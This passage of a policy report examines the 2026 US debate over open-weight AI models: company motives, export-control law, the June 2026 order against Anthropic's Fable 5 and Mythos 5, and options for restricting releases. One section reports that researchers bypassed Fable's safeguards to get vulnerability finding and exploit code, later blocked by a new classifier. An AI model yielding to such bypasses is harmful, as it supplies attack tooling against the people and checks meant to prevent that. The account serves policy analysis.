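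He agreed with the letter about competition and customer control, but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case.

The point about a secret model is sound whether or not one trusts Amodei. His argument about business use is less complete because it addresses misuse but not the alignment problems he lists beside it. A legitimate business could suffer if its model had a hidden flaw or behaved in unintended ways. A ban on business use would reduce that risk, which was one of the concerns in the House committees' November report.

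Someone who opposes a ban on open weights "as a category" can also support strict rules. The developer of a closed model can satisfy a safety test partly by filtering requests and watching for abuse, which the developer of an open model can't do once the weights are out. A test that took this into account could block the most capable open models while allowing closed models of equal ability. Amodei says testing should decide the question, and he points to research that may make open models safer.

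Masnick (2026) writes in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He compares distillation to reading and says it is nonsense for Treasury Secretary Bessent to call it theft. He adds that Anthropic itself paid a large settlement over a library of pirated books. The headline exaggerates, because chip controls affect closed Chinese models as much as open ones and a developer may still distil its own models. But Masnick is right that all three measures would hinder Anthropic's competitors.

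### What closed companies would gain

The first claim in the charge is easy to support, and Amodei conceded it in the case of a ban on Chinese models. An Andreessen Horowitz article cites an estimate that switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent in 2025 and saved customers $25 billion. Companies that sell closed models would presumably have lost much of that amount in revenue.

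Anthropic has a lot to lose. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in June an early Anthropic investor said customers were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude, and called this a risk to watch. In the same report, Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, said that some open models were as good "without the price tag".

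How much a closed company would gain depends on which limit the government imposes. If the government stopped American firms from using Chinese models, Airbnb and DoorDash would have to find replacements, and some of their money would probably go to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A rule against publishing American weights would help the closed companies much less at present, because Chinese models are stronger than the American open ones and would still be available. It would help them more if Meta or Amazon were about to publish a model as good as theirs.

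The charge fits a ban on Chinese models better than it fits the original argument about American releases. If OpenAI cared only about revenue, it would have little reason to worry about Amazon's Ergo while customers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made an openly economic case against open weights in a newsletter post about Kimi K3, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) answers that free substitutes are no great threat if customers will still pay for the best models, and that if they won't, customers have decided the extra quality isn't worth the price. It argues that a ban would legally protect a few American firms from competition.

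Stout's answer leaves out the possibility that customers may value a frontier model highly for a few months, until a rival copies its abilities and gives them away. The developer may then fail to recover its costs even though people wanted the product, a problem that patents are usually granted to prevent. Both sides can argue about whether this is happening from evidence on revenue and investment, without mentioning the PLA.

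### What they have asked for

OpenAI put its requests in writing in March 2025, when the White House was collecting proposals for an AI plan. Lehane (2025), writing for the company, compared DeepSeek to Huawei and warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. Lehane called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and said it had to hand over user data on government demand.

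The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group that studies internet policy, accused OpenAI of asking the government to ban a competitor. OpenAI's request was narrower. Lehane's list of possible security rules for data centres in friendly countries included "banning the use of PRC-produced equipment", such as Huawei's chips, "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear whether this meant all Chinese models or only those that failed some test. Either way, OpenAI wanted a rule that could exclude DeepSeek's models from many of the world's data centres.

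OpenAI did not ask for limits on American open models in this document. Lehane called open versus closed a "false choice" and wanted open models to be readily available to developers in friendly countries. He also used competition with China to support requests unrelated to DeepSeek's weights, including federal protection from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reports that Anthropic raised concerns about DeepSeek in its own submission.

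By 2026 OpenAI's public statements were friendlier to openness. A spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness" and that they showed the need for a national framework to test new models quickly and get strong tools to defenders. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that OpenAI had not explained how the framework would work. OpenAI then signed the July letter, while continuing to warn officials about distillation.

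The evidence about private lobbying is weaker. A person close to the administration told Axios that leading AI labs "or their allies" had come every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source was anonymous, and the phrase doesn't identify a company. The *New York Times* article had stronger sourcing, drawing on more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry, although some of them may have worked for companies on the other side of the debate. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

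According to AI Directory, public filings show that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000. Both companies lobbied on many subjects, including government purchasing and export controls, so the totals don't show what either said about open models.

Amodei's denial conflicts with these reports less than it seems to, because "restrictions on Chinese rivals" could describe his own proposals on chips and distillation, which Anthropic promotes openly. If Anthropic privately asked for a ban on Chinese open models, his statement would still be literally true, since that is not a ban on all open weights. But it would be badly misleading, because he also wrote that he doesn't consider such bans useful. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened. It shows that both companies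 have asked for measures that would hold back Chinese competitors, but not that either has asked the government to stop American developers from publishing weights.

### What follows from an interest

A warning is not false just because the speaker profits from it. A chemist who sells smoke alarms may be right that a house is likely to burn down. But the profit makes the warning weaker evidence, by an amount that can be roughly calculated.

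Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new open model is dangerous, and then hears a warning. How much they should change their estimate depends on how likely the speaker was to give the warning if the model was dangerous, and how likely if it was not. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Estimate after the warning |
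|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tester with nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Company that profits from the warning | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Company that would warn in any case | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Company that loses money by warning | 30% | 3% | 91% |

In the third row the warning is worthless, so it leaves the estimate at 50 per cent rather than lowering it. A warning would be a reason to think the model safe only if the company were less likely to warn about real dangers than imaginary ones, which makes no sense. Sacks's claim about what the closed labs want may therefore be a good reason to ignore their assurances, but it is no reason to think that Kimi K3 is harmless.

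A company's interest matters most when nobody else can check what it says. Only Anthropic can see the account records behind its distillation figures, for example. Claims about open models are easier to check in this respect than claims about closed ones, since anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat Anthropic's tests of the model's safeguards.

The signatories of the July letter agree with Amodei that a developer can't control weights after publishing them, so that claim needs no checking. Lehane linked to a Cisco test to support his claim that DeepSeek's models help more readily with harmful requests, but he gave no source for calling the company state-controlled.

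A speaker with a stake in the outcome can also mislead by leaving things out. Lehane warned about user data without mentioning that a business running DeepSeek's weights on its own servers doesn't normally send DeepSeek any data. The warning was reasonable for people who used DeepSeek's app but much weaker for people who downloaded the model, and the phrase "freely available" didn't distinguish between the two groups.

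The argument about China also has supporters who don't sell AI. NTIA worried about military use of American weights in 2024, and Britain's AISI has measured how quickly open models catch up with closed ones at hacking. Their work is not fully independent of the companies, since NTIA relied on OpenAI for its account of state-backed hackers using ChatGPT. But most of this evidence would hold even if OpenAI and Anthropic were proven insincere.

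Insincerity would be hard to prove because people often come to believe what is good for their employer, and companies tend to hire people who already agree with them. An executive can be honest about a danger and still notice it sooner because it comes from a competitor.

### What supporters of open weights gain

The same questions apply to the companies that signed the July letter. Forlini thinks everyone who spoke against a ban had a business interest in preventing one. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it gains when more firms can run their own. Its largest customers among the AI labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are designing their own chips to try to depend on it less, and users of open models could replace some of that demand. Nvidia also develops open models. An analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that Nvidia can offer them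 cheaply because they help sell chips, which puts pressure on Anthropic's prices. Amodei's first proposal, on chip sales to China, would cost Nvidia money.

Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Google also publishes its own open models, Gemma, and sells closed ones, so it could gain or lose from a ban. Firms such as Replit, which builds coding products on other companies' models, want lower prices. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own parts of startups that would have to pay closed-model companies if they couldn't use open models.

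OpenAI had a reason to sign apart from any belief in openness. It had worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a few weeks after Washington forced Anthropic's best models off the market. Forlini suggests that the company feared officials would get used to deciding which models it could sell.

The list of 270 names is therefore less impressive than it looks. Many of the signatories buy, host or invest in the same kind of product, so they would probably have agreed whether or not the letter's safety claims were right. DoorDash, a heavy user of Chinese models, signed the letter. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Interconnects, whose work this report cited earlier as evidence on open models, also signed, so their judgements deserve the same caution as Anthropic's.

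None of this makes the letter wrong. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in lends some support to its claim that defenders need capable models, but that is a single case, and the signatories offer no measurements. Sacks has made a stronger argument. According to Webull, he said that restrictions on open models would not stop Chinese labs from releasing the next Kimi. This is plainly true of a ban on use inside the United States, regardless of Sacks's investments.

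Chinese state media make the same charge. China Daily published *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) two days after Amodei's reply. China has an interest in keeping foreign markets open to its models, so the article adds little evidence about American companies' motives.

### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

Mark Zuckerberg published the longest defence of the open side in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026. He argues that safety comes from a balance of power. A trial would be unfair if just one side could call on a superintelligent AI lawyer, but he thinks courts would become fairer than they are today if both sides could. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, saying that if everyone has equally good tools, people will use them to find and fix flaws everywhere. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of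 the specific risks others talk about (Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026)).

Zuckerberg opposes limits on foreign open models because he thinks they would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate power in fewer companies. He would rather make American open models the best in the world, and to do that he wants fewer restrictions on training data and the freedom to distil, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He also wants to keep the export controls on chips, and warns that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead.

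The comparison with lawyers works when both sides need the same tool and have the same chance to use it, but less well for biological weapons, where the defence may take years to build. Zuckerberg thinks there is little history to judge this risk by and would change strategy if "harmful examples emerge". That may be reasonable for a hosted service, which a company can alter overnight, but a change of strategy would come too late for weights people had already downloaded.

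Zuckerberg's reasoning about China is also hard to reconcile with open release. He calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", but a developer that published its best model would give up that lead to Moonshot and Alibaba the same day. The essay avoids this problem because he mostly promises free or cheap access to AI that Meta runs itself, in which case Meta keeps the weights, as OpenAI does. On open weights, he promises only that Meta will resume releasing "some" models.

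The models released with the essay were small. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta made the Muse Glimmer family by distilling its larger closed model, Muse Spark, and designed it to run on a laptop. Meta also said that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) put that release a few weeks away. By December 3 the best American open-weight model came from Amazon, so whatever Meta had published by then was not at the frontier. Releasing laptop models gives China almost nothing it lacks, but it is also almost no sacrifice for Meta.

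Meta has commercial reasons for its position. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes a 2024 passage in which Zuckerberg wrote that the company had to avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem". Nolan adds that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness might set Meta apart and win it political support. The looser data rules Zuckerberg asks for would help Meta's closed models as much as its open ones. OpenAI also used competition with China to argue for easier access to training data in 2025.

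### Conduct that cost the speaker something

Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and its willingness to lose their business is some evidence that its concern about China is real. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the refusal also makes it harder for Chinese rivals to distil Claude, and a company may accept losing some customers to protect the rest of its business.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was more expensive. In February 2026 the company refused to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department blacklisted it. A judge blocked the blacklisting in March, according to PPC Land, but by then Anthropic had sued the government and made powerful enemies. A company that only wanted favours from Washington would have avoided that fight. The episode shows that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle ahead of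 revenue, but the principle concerned the American military's use of AI, so it is weak evidence about the company's motives on open weights.

Anthropic has also resisted a restriction on its own products. When the White House raised a security vulnerability in the summer, the company disputed how serious it was, and the government imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic may have been right about the vulnerability. But the dispute shows why outsiders should not leave the judgment of how dangerous a model is to any developer, even one that supports mandatory testing.

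If Amodei wanted a ban on Chinese models, his reply made one harder to get. He wrote publicly that a ban would not work and would shield companies like his, and opponents can now quote him if the idea returns. However, he wrote the reply under heavy criticism, three days after the letter appeared, when staying silent would also have hurt him. His position on chips is better evidence of conviction in one respect, because he says he set it out in January, six months before Kimi K3.

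OpenAI has published an open-weight model, which shows that it doesn't object to open weights in principle. But it keeps its best models closed, so the release put little of its revenue at risk. Signing the July letter put even less at risk. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as trying to occupy both sides of the divide.

Employees have sometimes gone further than their companies. In late July more than 1,200 people at frontier labs signed a petition asking Washington to develop tools for slowing AI development if it began to escape human control. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown. The petition is good evidence that fear of AI is common inside these companies and not just something their lobbyists say. But it was about the pace of development everywhere, and signing it didn't commit anyone to a view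 on Chinese models or open weights.

On the other side, Meta gave up a possible advantage by opposing limits on foreign open models. A ban on Kimi and Qwen would have left American businesses looking for an open-weight supplier, and Meta was preparing to become one again. Zuckerberg's opposition is therefore more credible than his requests for looser data rules. Smaller American companies that publish weights, such as Arcee AI and Reflection, took less of a risk when they signed the July letter, because it never mentions China and so does not commit them to defending their Chinese competitors.

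## Which restrictions the argument could justify

Even if publishing a particular American model would help China, that alone doesn't justify banning its release. A developer that posts a model's weights can't keep people in one country from getting them, so a ban would also deny the model to a hospital in Ohio and a university in Warsaw. A ban makes sense only if it would keep the model from China for long enough to matter, and if no milder measure would cause the same delay.

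The right measure also depends on how China gets the capability. If Alibaba improves Qwen using answers from Claude, stopping Amazon from publishing a model would not prevent that.

| Measure | What it closes or narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Release restriction on American weights | Downloads of new American models | Theft, know-how, distillation of hosted models, independent development |
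| Use restriction on Chinese models in the United States | None of the five routes to China | All five |
| Weight security | Weight theft, and some theft of know-how if it also covers staff and documents | Downloads, distillation, independent development |
| Chip controls | Independent development, and training on distilled answers or stolen know-how | Downloads and weight theft, though China can run fewer copies |
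| Limits on distillation | Distillation of hosted models | Downloads (including distillation of downloaded models), theft, independent development |
| Testing before release | Nothing by itself, but it can show which releases to delay | All five, unless someone can act on a bad result |

Banning the use of Kimi in the United States would not deprive the Chinese government of anything, so restrictions on use need a different justification, such as dependence on Chinese suppliers or hidden flaws in the models. Amodei's three preferred measures (chip controls, deterring distillation and mandatory testing) would restrict open release only when a model failed the tests.

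### Published material and export controls

American export controls cover technology and software as well as goods, but they mostly exempt published material. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online collection of federal regulations (eCFR), exempts unclassified technology or software once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example by posting it on a public website.

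Some published encryption software remains controlled despite the exemption, as do files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. Model weights resemble the firearm files in that a person can put them into a machine and get a working result without understanding them. The Commerce Department could try to write a similar exception for weights, but it has not.

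### The January 2025 rule

The Commerce Department came closest in the last week of the Biden administration, when its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This rule, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on American chips. Beijing's draft of October 2026 reportedly uses the same 10²⁶ limit.

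Officials would refuse licences for most countries by default. Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. Foreign customers could still use the models through an API.

The rule did not cover published weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one bank in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

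The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for leaving open models out. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, judged the best ones weaker than the best closed models, and thought that for now their benefits outweighed their risks. Open models let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build many of the leading translation applications. The bureau also pointed out that only the developer, its negotiating partners and thieves can use a closed model's weights, which resembles the complaint that secrecy keeps out the wrong people.

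The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. The bureau reasoned that no one would need to steal such a model for a hostile purpose when they could download a better one. The exemption applied whatever country the open model came from, so a strong Chinese release would have exempted weaker American closed models.

This reasoning applies equally to publishing an American model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The bureau made a related point when it wrote that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective because equivalents would be available abroad.

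However, the rule compared models by their combined results on widely used tests, which can hide a large lead in one dangerous skill, such as the American lead over Kimi K3 in hacking. The number of training operations also becomes a less informative measure of capability as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed kept halving every eight months, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10²⁶-operation model from January 2025 with about a seventh as many operations, well below the limit.

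Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. The department was objecting to the rule as a whole, not finding that exporting closed weights is safe.

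### Senator Hawley's bill and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader separation in his Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would have prohibited imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China. It also targeted joint research and American investment in Chinese AI.

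Read literally, the bill, which Congress did not pass, could have made it illegal for an American to download R1, and perhaps to publish weights that people in China could download. It therefore combined restrictions on use and release, which address different problems.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers and asked the government to support open models, for example by helping start-ups and academics get computing power. It argued that American open models had strategic value because they could become global standards. The plan also called for stronger enforcement of chip controls, so the administration still wanted to slow China down, but not by restricting American releases.

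### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Three days later, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either one.

The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both products for everyone.

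According to Just Security, the order probably rested on the Commerce Department's power to tell a company, by private letter, that it needs an export licence. The department regularly uses such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented, and it departed sharply from the 2025 rule, which had left API access unrestricted because it let foreigners use a model without getting its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, asks what legal basis there is for treating access to a hosted model as an export at all.

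The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, denying foreigners this ability had almost no marginal effect. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

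The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to share information about attacks on their safeguards. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the restrictions referred to such commitments.

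The episode shows how much control a developer keeps over a hosted model. Anthropic withdrew Fable from users worldwide on June 12, the day the order arrived, then restored it with a new classifier as a safeguard. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, people could have downloaded them for three days before the order. The order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but it could not have recalled those already abroad or added the classifier to them.

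The episode also shows that denying a hosted model to foreigners is a crude restriction. Americans lost access too, and foreigners could turn to Chinese models that the US government could not switch off. An order limited to customers in China or under Chinese control would have been much easier for Anthropic to follow, since it already refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Some of those customers would still have gained access through resellers, as the distillers did.

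It is less clear whether a similar letter could stop an American company from publishing weights. Weights don't qualify for the exemption until they are published, so the department might argue that posting them is an export that needs a licence. A developer would reply that the regulations are meant to leave publication unrestricted.

### Measures against Chinese open models

The American government has considered several restrictions on Chinese models without adopting a general ban. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes four options that officials had discussed:

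- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department would put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign organisations.
- The department would use its powers over risky technology supply chains.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would publish advice against using Chinese models.

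The first option would affect a company like Airbnb, which runs Qwen on American servers, but it would do little about a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 at home or abroad. The Entity List is poorly suited to downloaded models because it mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a listed company, and someone who downloads Kimi doesn't necessarily send Moonshot anything. Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. A listing might well deter businesses, but losing access to American chips and services would probably hurt Moonshot more.

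In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing powerful closed models before release. It did not plan to publish the framework, but Axios reported that the document explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since Chinese companies have little reason to volunteer.

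Leaving out American open models is harder to defend. Their developers can't add a safeguard after release, as Anthropic did with Fable, so testing before release matters more. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

In a September security advisory on distillation, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) accuse six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also allege that DeepSeek used distillation to train V3 and R1, which conflicts with DeepSeek's own account. The agencies' recommendations for limiting the damage could make distillation harder, but they don't restrict anyone's use of models that DeepSeek has already published.

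Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not put the firms on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a mixture of technical defences at American companies, bans on government purchases, and support for American open models. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The same month, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee recommended tracking where Chinese models run, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit extraction.

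A ban on government purchases is the easiest use restriction to justify, because a hidden flaw could do serious damage in a federal system and the government can pay for an alternative. A ban covering every start-up would cost far more and would mostly protect the start-ups' own systems and customers.

### A release restriction for models with a large lead

The argument about China best supports restricting the release of American models that are well ahead of anything China can download or build. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 would probably qualify, while Amazon's Ergo would not. The comparison should cover specific dangerous skills as well as overall scores, and include closed Chinese models, which the 2025 rule ignored.

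Such a restriction could be temporary. Commey assumes that China would get a substitute at a constant rate λ, in which case withholding the weights for T years achieves a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of the delay from withholding them permanently. If China would need six months on average to get a substitute, a six-month hold achieves 63 per cent of that delay and a one-year hold 86 per cent. The developer can then publish the weights and give other users most of the benefits of openness, while China gains little.

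If China would need 3.3 years on average to match a model, a one-year hold achieves only 26 per cent of what an indefinite hold would. A fixed time limit would therefore work badly for the models that are most important to withhold. It would be better to lift the restriction when tests show that a comparable model is available. CAISI already compares Chinese and American models, so the government could build on that work.

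A restriction also needs good security to be effective. If the government forbids a company to publish a model but lets it store the weights where a dishonest employee can copy them, everyone else loses access and China may get the model anyway. Giving defenders early access would make the delay more useful.

This restriction would affect almost nobody now, because the companies with the most advanced American models already keep them closed. It would matter if one of them decided to release its best model's weights, or if Meta caught up and did so. The restriction is therefore a precaution that imposes little burden, provided officials apply it as narrowly as intended. The June order is a reason to doubt that they would, since it removed a widely used product over an ability that weaker models apparently had too.

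### Enforcement, free speech and allies

A restriction on publishing models is easier to enforce than one on using published models. Few American companies can train a model at the frontier, and the government knows who they are, whereas millions of people can download a file. Khawam likewise argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. But a single leak could defeat a restriction on publishing, and a foreign developer could publish an equally good model. Officials would also have to decide how to treat people who further train a published model until it passes the limit. The 2025 rule allowed at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations of such extra training, about six times as many as V3's pre-training used.

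Export licences for individual downloads would not solve the problem because, as an article in Just Security points out, developers would have to check who their users were, which would destroy open access. The article supports judging open models one at a time instead. A developer could still give weights privately to approved laboratories, but that would be a controlled release, and each laboratory would give spies another place to steal them from.

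The First Amendment is a less certain obstacle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting weights is weaker, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument or explanation, though researchers do publish weights so that others can study them.

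American courts reviewing licensing systems for speech have long looked for clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. A private letter like the one Anthropic received, which gave no details of the security concern, would be a poor way to restrict publication. A public test with a short deadline and a right of appeal would be more likely to survive in court and would make it harder for officials to favour one company over another.

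The objection about allies has the most evidence. William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls have repeatedly encouraged buyers to find alternatives and other countries to develop them. His examples include night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. He also warns that loose controls let technology leak to rivals, and thinks neither side of the debate has a good answer. Another article in Just Security applies the concern to open weights, arguing that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China but would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

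A strong objection to a general ban is that it would leave a Korean university with Qwen and no American equivalent. A narrow restriction would still let Amazon publish Ergo and let any American company match the best Chinese open model. But users who have already built on Qwen have little reason to switch to an American model that is only as good. A model well ahead of the Chinese ones would be most likely to win them back, and the restriction would delay its release.
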